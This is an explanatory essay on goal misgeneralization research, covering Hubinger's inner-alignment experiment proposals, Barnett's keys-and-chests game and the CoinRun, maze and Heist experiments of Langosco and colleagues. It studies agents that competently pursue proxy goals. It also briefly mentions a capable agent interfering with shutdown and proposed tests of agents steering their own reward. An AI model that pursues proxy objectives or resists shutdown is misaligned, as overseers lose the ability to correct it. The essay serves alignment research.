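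Even when the agent's experience contains a clue about what is being rewarded, training may not use it. Suppose pressing a button always turns on a lamp ten seconds later, and the agent earns a reward when the lamp is on. The delay shows that the reward comes from the lamp. But training selects agents by their behaviour, and an agent whose goal is to press the button behaves exactly like one whose goal is light.

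### Two ways to fail

On 30 August 2019 Vladimir Mikulik, one of Hubinger's co-authors, published *2-D Robustness*, a short note on an idea that their paper had left out. The note distinguishes an agent that breaks in a new situation from one that competently achieves the wrong objective. Mikulik matched these with what Christiano had called benign and malign failures, respectively.

Researchers usually treated robustness as a single quantity, how much of its performance a system keeps when its surroundings change. Mikulik proposed splitting it into two axes, one for capabilities and one for alignment. On this view, making an agent's skills more robust is good only if its alignment becomes robust too. An agent whose skills still work when people try to shut it down might use them to interfere, so for some systems it could be better to be completely confused in new situations than to pursue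 the wrong goal competently.

He admitted that the usual measure was easier to use, since it only requires subtracting the test score from the training score, while there was no obvious way to measure his two axes separately. A commenter called William_S suggested using inverse reinforcement learning to infer the objective behind the agent's behaviour in the new situation, training a second agent on that objective, and counting how many training steps it needs to do as well as the first. The count would measure how much skill the first agent had kept, regardless of what it used that skill for. The idea is sensible, but it depends on inferring the objective correctly.

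### The maze with the green arrow

Within two weeks, between 6 and 10 September, Hubinger (2019) described five experiments in *Concrete experiments in inner alignment*. He had worked them out at OpenAI with Christiano as his mentor. He called the post "mostly just a brain dump" and told readers they did not need his permission to take up any of the ideas.

In one proposed experiment, researchers would include the agent's latest reward in each observation. During testing, they would falsify the displayed reward to find out whether the agent kept pursuing the original reward or followed the displayed one. In another, they would give the agent a way to increase its reward in the next episode and measure whether it did so.

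The proposed experiment closest to those of 2021 was called "objective unidentifiability". Researchers would train an agent in an environment where several simple objectives explained the reward equally well, then test it in one where pursuing those objectives would lead to different behavior. They would look in particular for an agent that competently pursued a proxy in the new environment while doing badly on the true reward. Hubinger thought a clear case could help persuade people that inner alignment was a real issue. He also thought the network might need a layer that solves an optimization problem each time it runs, so that the network could search without having to learn how.

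On 23 September Hubinger published a full proposal for this experiment, which he said was the one he most wanted someone to do. He wrote it for readers who knew machine learning but had not read all of *Risks from Learned Optimization*. In his example, an agent learns to get to the end of small mazes, where there is always a green arrow. The test maze is larger and has the arrow somewhere else. The agent may get lost, navigate to the end, or navigate to the arrow. Hubinger defined the last outcome as a failure of inner alignment, because the agent's capabilities generalize but its objective does not.

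This reverses the roles in CoinRun, where the object is the goal and the place is the proxy. One reader liked the example because, when he saw the larger maze, he could not tell whether the agent was supposed to find the arrow or leave the maze.

Hubinger suggested training the agent with a standard algorithm such as PPO. He believed that existing systems could show the effect, but called this a questionable assumption because agents might not yet be able to use their skills in new environments. The IMPALA agents of December 2018 had done so on new CoinRun levels, but Hubinger wanted agents whose skills would still work after a larger change.

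He also believed the network had to search internally, because otherwise it would have no objective that could fail to generalize. He thought LSTMs, a common kind of network with memory, and Transformers, the design behind modern language models, might learn to search by default, but he was not confident.

He also expected agents to favour proxies that were easy to pursue and simple to describe in terms of what the agent observes. He expected researchers to see side-effect proxies before instrumental ones, because an agent with an instrumental proxy has to plan further ahead. The sweeping robot only has to keep sweeping, while the dust collector has to work out that cleaning the room is the best way to achieve its goal.

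He illustrated the instrumental case with dirt in a dustpan. A commenter objected that putting dirt in the dustpan makes the room clean, not the other way round, which would make the dustpan a side-effect proxy. The prediction would be hard to test if people could not agree on how to classify an example made up to explain it.

Hubinger also worried that a demonstration might be trivial. If researchers build an environment in which two rewards agree exactly throughout training, nobody should be very surprised when the agent follows the wrong one. He thought even such a demonstration would convey a good part of the problem, but he wanted an environment natural enough to show that the failure was not confined to artificial cases, with few enough obvious proxies that researchers could test for each. He expected finding such an environment to be a significant part of the project. His first choice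 was a physics sandbox, a simulated world of objects that obey physical laws, and he mentioned Minecraft and simple grids as alternatives.

Rohin Shah summarized both September proposals in the *Alignment Newsletter*, a digest, on 7 October 2019. The newsletter lists as a desirable property that the proxies should not be identical in training. CoinRun lacks this property, but it has the advantage that nobody designed it to produce a wrong goal. OpenAI put the coin at the end of every level for its own reasons.

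### Keys, chests and appetite

Matthew Barnett responded to Hubinger on 26 September with a game in which the proxy and the reward do not match exactly. An agent moves around a grid maze containing keys and chests. It picks up any key it walks onto and can carry any number of them. If it walks onto a chest while holding a key, it opens the chest, earns a reward, and uses up both the key and the chest.

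With K keys and C chests in the maze, the agent can open at most min(K, C) chests. In training there are far more chests than keys, so the limit is K and each key is worth one reward. Barnett expected the agent to learn to collect keys and pay little attention to chests, since it would nearly always run into a chest on the way to the next key. In the test there are far more keys than chests, so the limit is C and any keys beyond C are useless.

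Barnett compared the keys to calories. Food was scarce where humans evolved, so a strong appetite helped them survive and reproduce. Many people now have plenty of food and still crave it, sometimes to the point of harming their ability to reproduce. One reader added the opposite case. Sunlight and company used to be abundant and are now scarce for many people, who miss them but make little effort to get them.

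Keys and chests are separate in training, unlike the coin and the end of a CoinRun level. The agent earns reward only for opening a chest, not for picking up a key, so its experience contains evidence about what the reward is for. An agent that learned to collect keys would therefore be a less trivial result than one that followed a perfectly matched proxy.

To show that the agent was competent, Barnett wanted to test it in a much larger maze than any it had trained on. He proposed comparing it with two hand-written programs, one that collected keys as efficiently as possible and one that opened as many chests as possible. If the agent behaved more like the key collector, that would be good evidence that it had learned the proxy goal of collecting keys. The comparison also helps avoid mistaking incompetence for a wrong goal.

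He overstated the likely failure when he wrote that the agent would spend all its time collecting keys without getting any reward. Under his rules, an agent with a key opens any chest it walks onto, so it would probably earn some rewards by accident and waste time on useless keys in between. A commenter similarly guessed that the agent would open chests it came across while picking up keys.

The same commenter thought the result would depend on how much the agent could see. An agent that saw the whole maze might discover the best policy, going to the nearest key and then to the nearest chest, which still works when keys are plentiful. An agent that saw only the five-by-five block of squares around it, and remembered where it had been, would have to explore. It would learn to take every key it saw, and in the test it might keep doing so instead of looking for chests.

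Another commenter thought this was one of the best suggestions so far, but doubted that it would demonstrate mesa-optimization if the agent's policy were very simple. The commenter wrote that even then, people would have a concrete agent to disagree about.

### Shah's doubts

Shah, then at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley, had already written his own proposal when Hubinger published his. Shah agreed that the experiment should look for agents that keep their skills but not their objective, that the main problem was having many possible proxies, and that the environment and network design were the hard parts.

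He doubted that existing networks would learn general skills in simple environments, though he thought they might in complex ones with enough data. He thought researchers would probably need something like SATNet, a network layer that solves logic problems. He also made two forecasts for Hubinger's maze, assuming a network with memory. If the test only moved the arrow, he thought the agent would more likely than not keep its skills and go to either the end of the maze or the arrow. If the maze was also larger, he thought the agent would more likely than not fail completely. The 2021 CoinRun test was of the easier type, since it moved the coin and changed nothing else.

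Shah also disagreed that the network had to search. He argued that an agent can learn heuristics that work well in new situations without any search, and that an observer can still infer an objective from its behaviour. In the Alignment Newsletter, he wrote that he did not expect any "part" of the network to compute the objective. On Shah's view, ordinary game-playing networks were suitable subjects, whereas on Hubinger's, researchers first needed a network that could learn to search, and perhaps a way of telling that it had.

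Shah wanted an environment as realistic as Minecraft, because he cared about convincing machine learning researchers. This would have made the result harder to dismiss as artificial, but also much harder to produce. He was less interested than Hubinger in which proxies agents tend to learn. He thought there were so many possible objectives that regular training would almost inevitably lead to a wrong one, and that knowing which one would not help much.

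He was more confident about Barnett's game. He would have preferred a more complex environment but thought this was a great one to start with. He wrote in the Alignment Newsletter that when the true objective is Y and the agent has to do X to get Y, it seemed particularly likely that "even current systems would learn to competently pursue X". This is hard to reconcile with his forecast that the agent would probably fail in a larger maze, since Barnett's test also used a larger maze. Another contributor to the same issue supported such experiments but was a bit sceptical that current techniques could demonstrate the powerful learned search behind the worst outcomes.

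Hubinger and Shah both invited other people to do the work. Hubinger offered to help anyone interested. Shah said he was not planning to work on his proposal soon and asked only that people let him know, so that they would not duplicate each other's efforts. Several posts that cited Mikulik's note over the next year were about definitions, including one in February 2020 on the difference between robustness and inner alignment and one by Hubinger in November 2020 on terminology. On 23 June 2021 the CoinRun team posted its observations online, including a version of Barnett's keys and chests.

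## The 2021 experiments: CoinRun, mazes, and keys and chests

Jack Koch and Lauro Langosco each had the idea of demonstrating goal misgeneralization in a working agent. The AI Safety Camp, which also helped fund the project, brought them together with three other researchers. One of these, Lee Sharkey, suggested using the Procgen games and devised the experiment of moving the coin. The team released a preprint in May 2021. On 23 June, Koch (under the user name jbkjr) and Langosco presented the results to other alignment researchers in *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures* (jbkjr and Langosco, 2021), and several of them commented in detail. Koch and Langosco hoped the examples would do for inner alignment what the CoastRunners boat had done for reward misspecification.

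The revised version by Langosco and colleagues appeared in July 2022 at the machine learning conference ICML, with David Krueger as a new author. It added a baseline for CoinRun, counts for some of the results, and a study of the actor and the critic. It also changed the objects in one of the mazes.

### The common set-up

All four games are from Procgen, and the team made small changes to them. In each one, PPO trained an IMPALA network without memory for 200 million steps, normally on 100,000 levels at Procgen's "hard" setting. Four workers each ran 64 copies of the game, so a round of 256 steps per copy produced 65,536 steps in total. Training took about 3,000 rounds.

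The network receives one image at a time and has no memory of earlier ones. In CoinRun the view follows the character, so a coin the agent has left far enough behind disappears from its input. Even an agent that valued coins highly would then have no way of knowing there was one to go back for. The test is therefore most informative when the coin is on the screen and within reach.

The agents first encountered the changed kind of level during the test, except in one experiment that mixed randomly placed coins into the training levels. Langosco and colleagues report that the behaviour was consistent across ten random seeds, which is reassuring because the random starting weights can affect which goal an agent learns.

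### Moving the coin

In training, the coin was worth 10 points and was in its usual place at the far right. For the test, the team generated new levels and put the coin in a random place the character could reach.

The test levels differed from the training levels in layout and in the position of the coin. The new layouts probably did little harm to the agent's performance, because it had trained on so many levels, and it did keep its skills. Koch and colleagues report that it sometimes ran into the coin by accident on its way to the end of the level. According to Rohin Shah's summary, it jumped when it reached the end.

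Neither a loss of skill nor a wrong reward therefore caused the low score. The test does not show whether the agent was indifferent to coins or failed to recognize one in an unfamiliar place. Langosco and colleagues mention the second possibility but still classify the behaviour as goal misgeneralization, because the agent travels competently to the wrong position. The difference could matter for repairing the agent, since a poor coin detector and a preference for the wall might need different remedies.

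The score alone is also a poor measure of how thoroughly the agent ignored the coin, because the agent will bump into many coins that happen to lie on its route. In *CoinRun* (2023), a later paper named after the game, an agent trained in the same way still got the coin in 59% of the test levels. Someone who saw only that figure might think the agent was trying to get coins but often failing.

The 2022 version therefore includes a baseline, for which the team measured how often an agent would hit the coin by accident if the coin were invisible. This gives the rate at which an agent that ignores coins should fail, by running past the coin to the end of the level. The agent trained with the coin always at the end failed less often than that.

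Langosco and colleagues do not explain the difference. The obvious explanation is that the agent had a weak tendency to go for coins. It could instead have learned a small reaction to a nearby coin, such as jumping, without learning to seek coins out, because in training a coin was always in view just before it got a reward.

The lower count could have another explanation. The team counted a case of goal misgeneralization only when the agent missed the coin and reached the end. If seeing a coin in a strange place sometimes made the agent die or get stuck, the count would fall even if the agent collected no more coins. To separate these explanations, the team would need to count the coins collected on the same levels with the coin visible and invisible.

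It is slightly too strong to say that the CoinRun agent "ignores the coin". The agent mainly ran to the right, but the coin may have influenced some details of its behavior.

### Adding a few random coins to training

The team then trained a series of agents with the coin placed randomly in some of the levels. The share of such levels was 0, 1, 2, 5 or 10% in the first version of the experiment, and the 2022 version extended the range to 20%. The team recorded two kinds of failure: dying or getting stuck, and reaching the end without the coin.

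Placing the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels made goal misgeneralization much less frequent, and larger shares helped more. Adam Shimi, commenting on the post by jbkjr and Langosco, read their plot as showing that 2% cut the frequency to about a third. With 100,000 training levels, 2% is 2,000 levels.

The same network, given the same algorithm and the same amount of training, can learn to recognize a coin and go to it. This is the best evidence that the training levels, rather than a limit of the network, caused the original failure.

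The result is also a little surprising, because an agent that ignored the coin in 2% of levels would lose so little reward that training could easily have left that behavior in place.

The way levels end may be part of the reason it didn't. If the agent runs past the coin to the wall, nothing there ends the level, so it stays until time runs out. Suppose an ordinary level takes 100 steps and the time limit is 1,000 steps, as in the original CoinRun. Out of 100 levels, the 98 ordinary ones then take 9,800 steps and the two with missed coins take 2,000. Those two levels supply about 17% of the agent's experience, and in them reaching the wall brings no reward. The team did not test this explanation, and the share would shrink as the agent learned to take the coins.

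Shimi also noticed in the same plot that the agents died or got stuck more often as the share of random coins went up. He guessed that a small number of random coins might teach an agent that running right is not enough, without giving it enough practice to do anything more complicated well. He asked how to test this experimentally.

The increase also means that the drop in goal misgeneralization to a third may overstate how much better the agents became at getting coins. In the 2021 version, the team measured both failures on levels with randomly placed coins, and an agent that dies on the way cannot also reach the end without the coin. Some of the drop could therefore come from agents that died sooner.

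For the 2022 version, the team measured deaths and stuck agents on levels like those each agent had trained on, where the coin is usually at the end. They measured goal misgeneralization on levels with randomly placed coins. This makes it easier to tell whether randomly placed coins harm an agent's ordinary play. But because the two failure rates in the new plot come from different sets of levels, readers cannot add them and treat the remainder as the share of coins collected.

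### Cheese in the corner

The CoinRun agent may have learned little more than to hold down one button and jump when something got in the way. The maze experiment, which follows an idea Hubinger proposed in 2019, partly addresses this concern.

In Procgen's Maze, a mouse must find a piece of cheese. Procgen generates a new maze for each level and normally puts the cheese at a random spot. The team trained an agent on levels where the cheese was always in the upper right corner, then tested it in the normal game. The agent ignored the cheese and went to the corner.

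The agent has to find a path to the corner of the maze, and that path can turn away from the corner before reaching it, so always moving in one direction would not work. A memorized series of moves would also fail, because the walls differ from level to level. The agent had evidently learned to navigate new mazes, and it used that skill to reach the corner even though there was no longer anything to collect there.

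Koch and colleagues at first suggested that in both experiments the network preferred a rule that was simple in terms of its actions, which for CoinRun meant moving as far right as possible. Shimi objected that navigating to a corner seemed much more complicated than always moving right, and he seems to have a point. The corner may still be simpler to learn than the cheese, because it is in the same place in every picture, but that makes it simpler to look for and doesn't simplify the agent's actions. Langosco and colleagues later separated the two cases, calling the proxy in CoinRun a direction and the one in the maze a location.

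Krueger proposed a further experiment for the 2022 version. The cheese appeared at random within a region in the upper right corner, and the team varied the size of the region from 1 to 16. At size 1 the cheese was always in the exact corner, but at larger sizes an agent that always went there would miss rewards in training.

As the region grew, the agent performed better in mazes where the cheese could be anywhere. But it kept using location as a proxy until the region was quite large, which Langosco and colleagues found somewhat surprising.

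This is less surprising if the agents learned a mixed rule, such as going to the upper right part of the maze and then taking any cheese they find there. Agents following this rule would earn full rewards in training at every size of region. They would fail only when the cheese was outside the region, which never happened in training. Such a rule fits the agents' behavior, but the experiment does not establish that they followed one.

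The same idea may explain why the maze agents were much harder to correct than the CoinRun agents. In a small share of CoinRun levels, the coin could be anywhere, including far from the end. The cheese had a new position in every maze, but it was always near the same corner. A few examples from the full range of positions may do more to correct an agent than many examples from a narrow range.

This cannot be the full explanation, because Shah and colleagues later found that mild variety near the end of the level was enough to correct a CoinRun agent. The two games also differ in other ways, such as how much of the level is on the screen, and the team did not test both kinds of variation in the same game.

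### Colour against shape

In CoinRun and the first maze, the agent could learn to pursue either an object or a place. To test whether the failure depends on one of the goals being a place, the team made a second version of the maze in which neither possible goal has a fixed position.

In the first version of the paper, the agent trained in mazes with a yellow gem at a random spot. The test mazes contained a yellow star and a red gem instead. Except when it got stuck in a corner, the agent went to the yellow star.

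For the 2022 version, the team trained the agent to reach a yellow diagonal line, then tested it with a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It again favoured colour, choosing the yellow gem in 89% of 102 trials. This figure leaves out cases where the agent could only reach the gem by going through the red line, since it would touch the line whichever object it was aiming for. The margin of error is about six percentage points.

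The gem was the familiar shape in the first version and the unfamiliar shape in the second, and the agent took the yellow object both times, so it is unlikely that it simply favoured gems or stars. Two sets of objects are little evidence for a general claim about colour and shape, and the team did not make one.

The agent's choice is harder to call a mistake here than in CoinRun, where the coin was still in the test levels and the agent could have taken it. The maze contained no yellow line, so the agent could not do what its training had rewarded. Langosco and colleagues say only that the choice would be a case of goal misgeneralization if the designers had wanted an agent that collects lines.

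The experiment is better evidence about inductive bias. The target in training was always a yellow line, so the rewards gave the agent no reason to prefer colour over shape, yet it clearly did. Shimi asked whether adding objects of the same colour but different shapes to the training could make an agent go by shape instead. These objects would make colour an unreliable guide to reward, much as placing the coin randomly did for the end wall in CoinRun.

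### Too many keys

In the earlier experiments, the proxy and the reward agreed perfectly in the original training levels. Barnett designed the game of keys and chests to avoid this, and the team built a version of it from the Procgen game Heist. As in Barnett's design, only opening a chest earns a reward.

The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, and the test mazes had twice as many keys as chests, so half of the keys in the test were useless. The agent still went out of its way to collect every key before it opened the last chest.

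Koch and colleagues describe the keys-and-chests agent's objective as collecting as many keys as possible while sometimes visiting chests. They suggest that the agent learned this objective because keys appeared more often than rewards but were still correlated with them.

The agent also occasionally tried to collect the keys it was already carrying, which the game displays in the top right corner of the screen. When it did, it spent the rest of the episode trying, while chests remained unopened.

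In training, chests were plentiful, so the agent would soon have used up any key it was carrying and would rarely have seen a row of spare keys in the display. In the test, the useless keys stayed in the display. Trying to pick up a picture of a key is partly a failure of skill, because the agent has misread the screen. But the mistake fits an attraction to keys, and it would be odd for an agent mainly interested in chests.

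How serious the ordinary hoarding was depends on whether the agent went on to open the chests. Shimi proposed a different description, in which the agent collects all the keys and then opens all the chests. Such an agent would eventually earn every reward, but later than necessary. This would be a much milder failure than running past the only coin in a level, because with the discount factor of 0.999 used in training, a detour of 100 steps lowers the value of a later reward by about 10%.

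The 2022 version reports a much lower average return in the test mazes than in the training mazes, which suggests that the agent left some chests unopened. However, the maximum return is limited by the number of keys in training and by the number of chests in the test. Unless these two numbers were the same, some of the difference would appear even for a perfect player. The team does not report the comparison with hand-written programs that Barnett had suggested, which would have dealt with this problem.

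Keys and chests is therefore the least clear-cut of the four demonstrations, but it also shows that an agent can overvalue a proxy even when its experience contains evidence against it.

### The first look inside

The CoinRun agent's behaviour raised the question of why its actor ran past coins, when Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues had found in 2020 that a coin on the screen generally raised the critic's estimate of success.

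Because only the actor chooses actions, the critic might have learned the intended goal even though the actor had not. Or both might have learned to ignore the coin when it was not in its usual place.

jbkjr and Langosco looked into this with the tools that Hilton's team had published. In levels with a random coin, the coin generally no longer made a positive contribution to the critic's estimate. They also repeated the search for features that respond to particular objects. In ordinary levels one feature had clearly picked out coins. In the changed levels several features responded to pictures with coins in them, but some of those pictures also had saws or coloured ground in common, and no feature seemed to detect a coin regardless of what was around it. They called these results somewhat inconclusive.

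They had more success with a simpler method, plotting the critic's estimate over one episode. The estimate may have reacted a little to the coin, but it rose far more when the agent was about to reach the wall.

Jacob Hilton replied under the post. He had no doubt that the agent was best described as trying to get to the end of the level, but he had several objections to the analysis of the network:

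- The agent under study had trained on the original version of CoinRun, with the squares that show speed. The team's test levels came from the Procgen version, which has no such squares. The test therefore changed more than the position of the coin, and the missing squares could have altered the network's responses.
- The team had used the changed levels twice, first to select the most important features and then to measure how much each contributed. A coin feature might still have contributed something, but too little for the method to select it. Hilton suggested selecting the features on ordinary levels and measuring them on the changed ones.
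- A smaller contribution from the coin could have two causes. The early layers might respond less to a coin in an odd place, or the later layers might give the response less weight. He thought it was probably a mixture of both.
- The pictures that illustrate a feature are the most extreme examples. A feature that gives coins only a small weight might still have coins in most of its pictures. In his own team's work, one feature had saws in all of its example pictures, although it often responded to platforms without any saws.

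These objections weaken the feature analysis more than the main result, because the agent's behaviour is visible without any of these tools. But they mean that the 2021 analysis could not settle whether the network had stopped detecting the coin or had stopped assigning value to it. The first objection also applies to the plot of a single episode if that plot came from the same agent.

### What the critic valued

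Langosco and colleagues took a more direct approach in 2022. They collected 950 images from the beginning, middle, and end of CoinRun levels, and from the area beyond the end wall, which an agent can reach only if the wall is passable. Some images showed a coin and others did not, and they compared the critic's average estimates.

The critic's estimate was much higher at the end of the level than at the beginning or in the middle. The coin made no significant difference at any stage, so the critic gave a high estimate at the end wall even when there was no coin there and therefore no reward.

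This comparison avoids most of Hilton's objections because it requires only reading the critic's output, not selecting features or interpreting example pictures. Its weakness is that it uses averages. If the coin raised the critic's estimate in some images and lowered it in others, the average effect could be zero even though the coin influenced the network.

The team also mapped how much the critic's estimate would change if each pixel changed slightly. The end wall stood out at least as much as the coin.

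In the appendix to the later version of their preprint, Koch and colleagues explain that they considered only the size of each pixel's influence in these maps, because they found it hard to make sense of whether the influence was positive or negative. Saws, for example, sometimes appeared to raise the estimate. From the maps alone, they concluded that the wall seemed more important than the coin, but that the coin might also be somewhat important.

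These results make it unlikely that the critic's value estimates reflected the intended goal and the actor failed to follow them. The critic had learned to associate success with the end of the level, which is a reasonable way to predict reward in training.

### Through the end wall

If the critic assigned a high value to the wall, the actor might have been heading for the wall too. We can't distinguish an actor that is heading for the wall from one that just keeps moving right on ordinary levels, because the wall is solid and both end up pressed against it.

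So the team made the end wall permeable. An actor that pursued what the critic valued should stop at the wall, or turn back after passing through it. The agent reached the wall 114 times, and every time it kept moving right and went through. The true rate of stopping on levels of this kind is therefore probably below about 3%.

In a typical episode, the critic's estimate peaked at about step 35, when the agent was just to the left of the wall, where the coin would have been in training. The agent then moved away from this position, even though the critic rated it most highly. Langosco and colleagues conclude that the actor learned "a non-robust proxy of a non-robust proxy", because the critic had learned to value the wall and the actor had learned only to move right.

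The experiment is strong evidence against the idea that the agent was trying to be at the wall, and weaker evidence against the idea that it was trying to touch the wall. In training the level ended at the wall, so an agent that headed for it might not have learned any settled behaviour for what to do next. But such an agent would probably stop or turn round at least some of the time. This one kept going right every time, which "move right" explains without any further assumption.

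The actor and the critic differ even though they share most of their network. One set of convolutional layers processes the picture for both, and only the final parts are separate. Langosco and colleagues attribute the difference to different inductive biases.

The two outputs also serve different functions, which might be enough to explain it. The critic estimates how likely a reward is and how soon it will come, so a wall that appears only at the end of a level is a very useful sign. The actor only chooses a move. In CoinRun, moving right is nearly always good whether or not the wall is in view, so the actor can do well without using the wall.

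Because of this difference, giving the agent a better critic might not prevent the failure. Langosco and colleagues point out that the actor could still go wrong even if the critic rated a state highly only when the agent could get the coin from there. If the coin is always at the far right in training, a critic with perfectly accurate estimates will rate moving right highly in level after level, and the actor can get high ratings without ever looking for the coin.

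## Whether these agents have goals

The CoinRun actor kept moving right even though its critic gave the highest value to the end wall, so it is hard to say what the agent's goal was, or whether "goal" is the right word. After the first preprint came out, David Krueger proposed a formal test for the 2022 version. The test compares two explanations of an agent's behaviour: that it pursues a goal, or that it reacts to what is in front of it.

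### Agents and devices

The test comes from *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018), which starts from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's observation that people explain some things by physics and others by beliefs and desires. Saying that a falling stone wants to reach the ground would not explain why its path is a parabola. A thermostat is a borderline case, because the rule "turn on the heating when it is cold" and the goal "keep the room near the chosen temperature" are about equally simple. Orseau and colleagues describe a device by a rule that turns inputs into outputs, and an agent by the function it optimizes. Which description fits a system better depends partly on what the observer already knows.

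Langosco and colleagues turn this into two probabilities for a trajectory τ:

p_agt(τ) = Σ_R p_agt(τ | R) η_agt(R)

p_dev(τ) = Σ_d p_dev(τ | d) η_dev(d)

R runs over possible reward functions and d over possible devices. p_agt(τ | R) is the probability that an agent pursuing R would produce the trajectory τ, and p_dev(τ | d) is the probability that device d would. The priors η_agt and η_dev are the candidates' weights before anyone sees the behaviour. Each sum is a mixture, a weighted average over all the candidates.

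A policy undergoes goal misgeneralization if it earns little reward in the changed environment and the trajectories τ it produces there are, on average, more probable under a model of goal-directed agents, p_agt(τ), than under a model of systems without goals, p_dev(τ). To estimate which goal the policy is pursuing, one weights each candidate reward function R by p_agt(τ | R) η_agt(R), which is the probability that an agent pursuing R would produce τ, multiplied by the prior probability of R.

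Laurent Orseau tested this in a grid of 20 by 20 squares, where any accessible square could be the goal. The candidate agents usually take one of the best steps towards their goal but sometimes make a mistake. The candidate devices receive as input only whether the square ahead is empty, a wall, the start or the goal. In the table, a smaller negative logarithm means a better explanation.

| Behaviour | −log p_agt | −log p_dev | Probability of an agent |
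|---|---|---|---|
| Goes to the goal in its usual place | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Goes to the usual place after the goal has moved | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Mostly wanders from an unfamiliar start | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| Goes to the goal wherever it is | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

The wandering behaviour stands for a capability failure. If agents and devices are equally likely beforehand, its probability of being an agent is

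p_agt / (p_agt + p_dev) = e⁻⁷² / (e⁻⁷² + e⁻⁶⁹) = 1 / (1 + e³) ≈ 0.047

The published figure of 0.0674 corresponds to a difference of about 2.6 between the two logarithms, not 3. Rounding can explain this, since numbers that round to 72 and 69 may differ by 2 to 4.

Langosco and colleagues generated these trajectories by rule, not with a trained network. The trajectories for goal misgeneralization took the shortest path from a random start to the place where the goal used to be. Those for capability failure moved at random for 50 steps, unless they happened to cross the old route from start to goal, in which case they followed it to the end. The calculation therefore confirms that the definition can be used to distinguish purposeful movement from aimless movement, but it doesn't establish that the CoinRun or maze agents move purposefully.

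### Skills that a little tuning brings out

Shah and colleagues wanted a definition that would also cover systems trained without rewards, such as language models. They call a model capable of a task if it can learn to do the task well with little tuning compared to training from scratch. They call its behaviour consistent with a goal if it does the corresponding task well without any tuning. Goal misgeneralization occurs when a model in a new situation is capable of the intended task but its behaviour is consistent only with some other goal. This definition does not require the model to represent the goal or to want to pursue it.

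Shah and colleagues' definition adds a requirement that the agents-and-devices definition lacks. If an agent goes purposefully to the wrong place and could not have learned to reach the right one without being retrained from scratch, Langosco and colleagues would call this goal misgeneralization, while Shah and colleagues would call it a capability failure. Shah and colleagues argue that their definition identifies the worrying cases more precisely.

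The CoinRun result needs one more experiment to strictly meet Shah and colleagues' definition. Someone would have to train the finished agent briefly on levels with randomly placed coins and check that it learned to collect them much faster than a new agent would. The 2021 team trained separate agents with some randomly placed coins from the start, which shows that the network can learn the skill but not that the original agent nearly had it. The original agent probably did, since it could already run, jump and avoid enemies. But the requirement could matter if the agent had failed to recognize coins in unfamiliar places, because whether it met the definition would then depend on how quickly it learned to recognize them. Shah and colleagues describe their account of capability as provisional, and deciding what counts as "quickly" takes considerable judgement.

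### An old problem under a new name

The failure has had several names. Hubinger used "objective robustness" in a November 2020 post on terminology, and Langosco and colleagues, the CoinRun team, adopted it. They later switched to Shah's term, "goal misgeneralization", because it stressed the connection with generalization and did not depend on any notion of optimization inside the network. They also wanted to avoid having two names for one thing. In their usage, a "goal" need not be a place or an object, so "keep moving right" qualifies.

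A sceptic might say that all of these names describe something machine learning researchers already knew about. The agent's reliance on the end wall reflects a spurious correlation, a pattern in the training data that fails elsewhere. The training is also underspecified, meaning that several solutions fit it equally well. Langosco and colleagues accept both descriptions. They claim only that an agent that stops acting competently has different consequences from one that competently does the wrong thing, and that earlier work had mostly not separated the two.

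They also argue that skill and goals are easier to separate in reinforcement learning than in image classification, because in a game skill is roughly knowing how the world works and having a goal is roughly knowing what to aim for.

A sceptic can point to the 2023 maze study *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, which traces an apparent preference for shape to an arbitrary choice of which colour channel the agent used to detect its target. That explanation makes the preference sound like a quirk of the agent's perception rather than a fact about what it wants.

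Still, describing an agent by its goal can be useful even if the goal comes from a quirk like this. An observer who knows only that a maze agent relies on a spurious cue can predict that it will do badly when the cheese moves. An observer who knows that it heads for the upper right corner can also predict its route through a maze they have never seen it play. That seems enough to justify "goal misgeneralization" as a separate name, though not to treat its cause as new.

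### One behaviour, several goals

The same behaviour may fit many goals. Langosco and colleagues note that an agent apparently heading for the end of a CoinRun level might instead be heading for a tall, left-facing wall. They consider one plausible wrong goal enough to show goal misgeneralization.

Inverse reinforcement learning has the same difficulty, and Langosco and colleagues use a distinction from that field. Some reward functions always lead to the same behaviour, such as when one is double the other. Researchers cannot tell these apart by experiment and do not need to. Other reward functions would lead to different behaviour in some situation the observer has not yet tried. Researchers can tell these apart by creating that situation, as the team did when it made the end wall permeable.

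Tests of an agent's goal work best when its skill is not in doubt. A clumsy agent trying to reach the coin and a skilful agent trying to reach the wall might both end up at the wall. To tell them apart, an observer needs to know what kinds of mistakes the agent tends to make, for example from its play on ordinary levels or from how it responds to a little tuning.

The formal definition also depends on the observer's choice of prior. Suppose that something crosses an empty grid of 20 by 20 squares in a straight line, taking 19 steps to the right. In the formulas of Orseau and colleagues, an agent whose goal is the last square takes all 19 correct steps with probability 1/20, after averaging over its unknown error rate. If each of the 400 squares is equally likely to be the goal, then

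p_agt ≈ 1/400 × 1/20 = 1/8,000

A device only needs to have the reaction "if the way ahead is clear, keep going right". Averaging over all the ways it might choose among four moves gives

p_dev = 6 / (20 × 21 × 22) = 1/1,540

With equal odds beforehand, the probability that the system is an agent is about 16%. But Orseau and colleagues considered only four possible goals in their experiments. If the last square were one of four possible goals, p_agt would be about 1/4 × 1/20 = 1/80, and the probability of an agent would be about 95%. Whether the same 19 steps count as a reaction or as the pursuit of a goal therefore depends on how many possible goals are considered.

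The CoinRun agent may not have a goal. Its actor seems to have learned mainly to move right, and a fixed reaction may explain that about as well as a goal does. The maze agent is a better candidate, because a short list of reactions could hardly have taken it to the corner in one unfamiliar maze after another.

The prior matters less when the behaviour is such strong evidence. In the grid experiment, the misgeneralizing trajectories were about 8 million times more probable under the agent mixture than under the device mixture, a difference of 15.9 in natural log probability. Even an observer who initially thought devices were a thousand times more common than agents would have concluded that this was an agent. However, the candidate goals have to include the right one. If the old goal square had not been on the list, the agent mixture would have had no simple explanation for a policy that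 kept going there.

Langosco and colleagues admit that a useful prior over goals is hard to define and that the calculation becomes intractable in larger environments. One way to find out what an agent with a given goal would do is to train a network to pursue that goal and record the results, but at 30 hours per training run, just 400 goals would take 12,000 hours. The definition also doesn't fit systems of several agents very well. For now, it makes the idea precise but doesn't give researchers a practical way to measure it, and the case for calling the CoinRun and maze results goal misgeneralization is based on changing the levels and watching the agents.

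### Ambiguity by design

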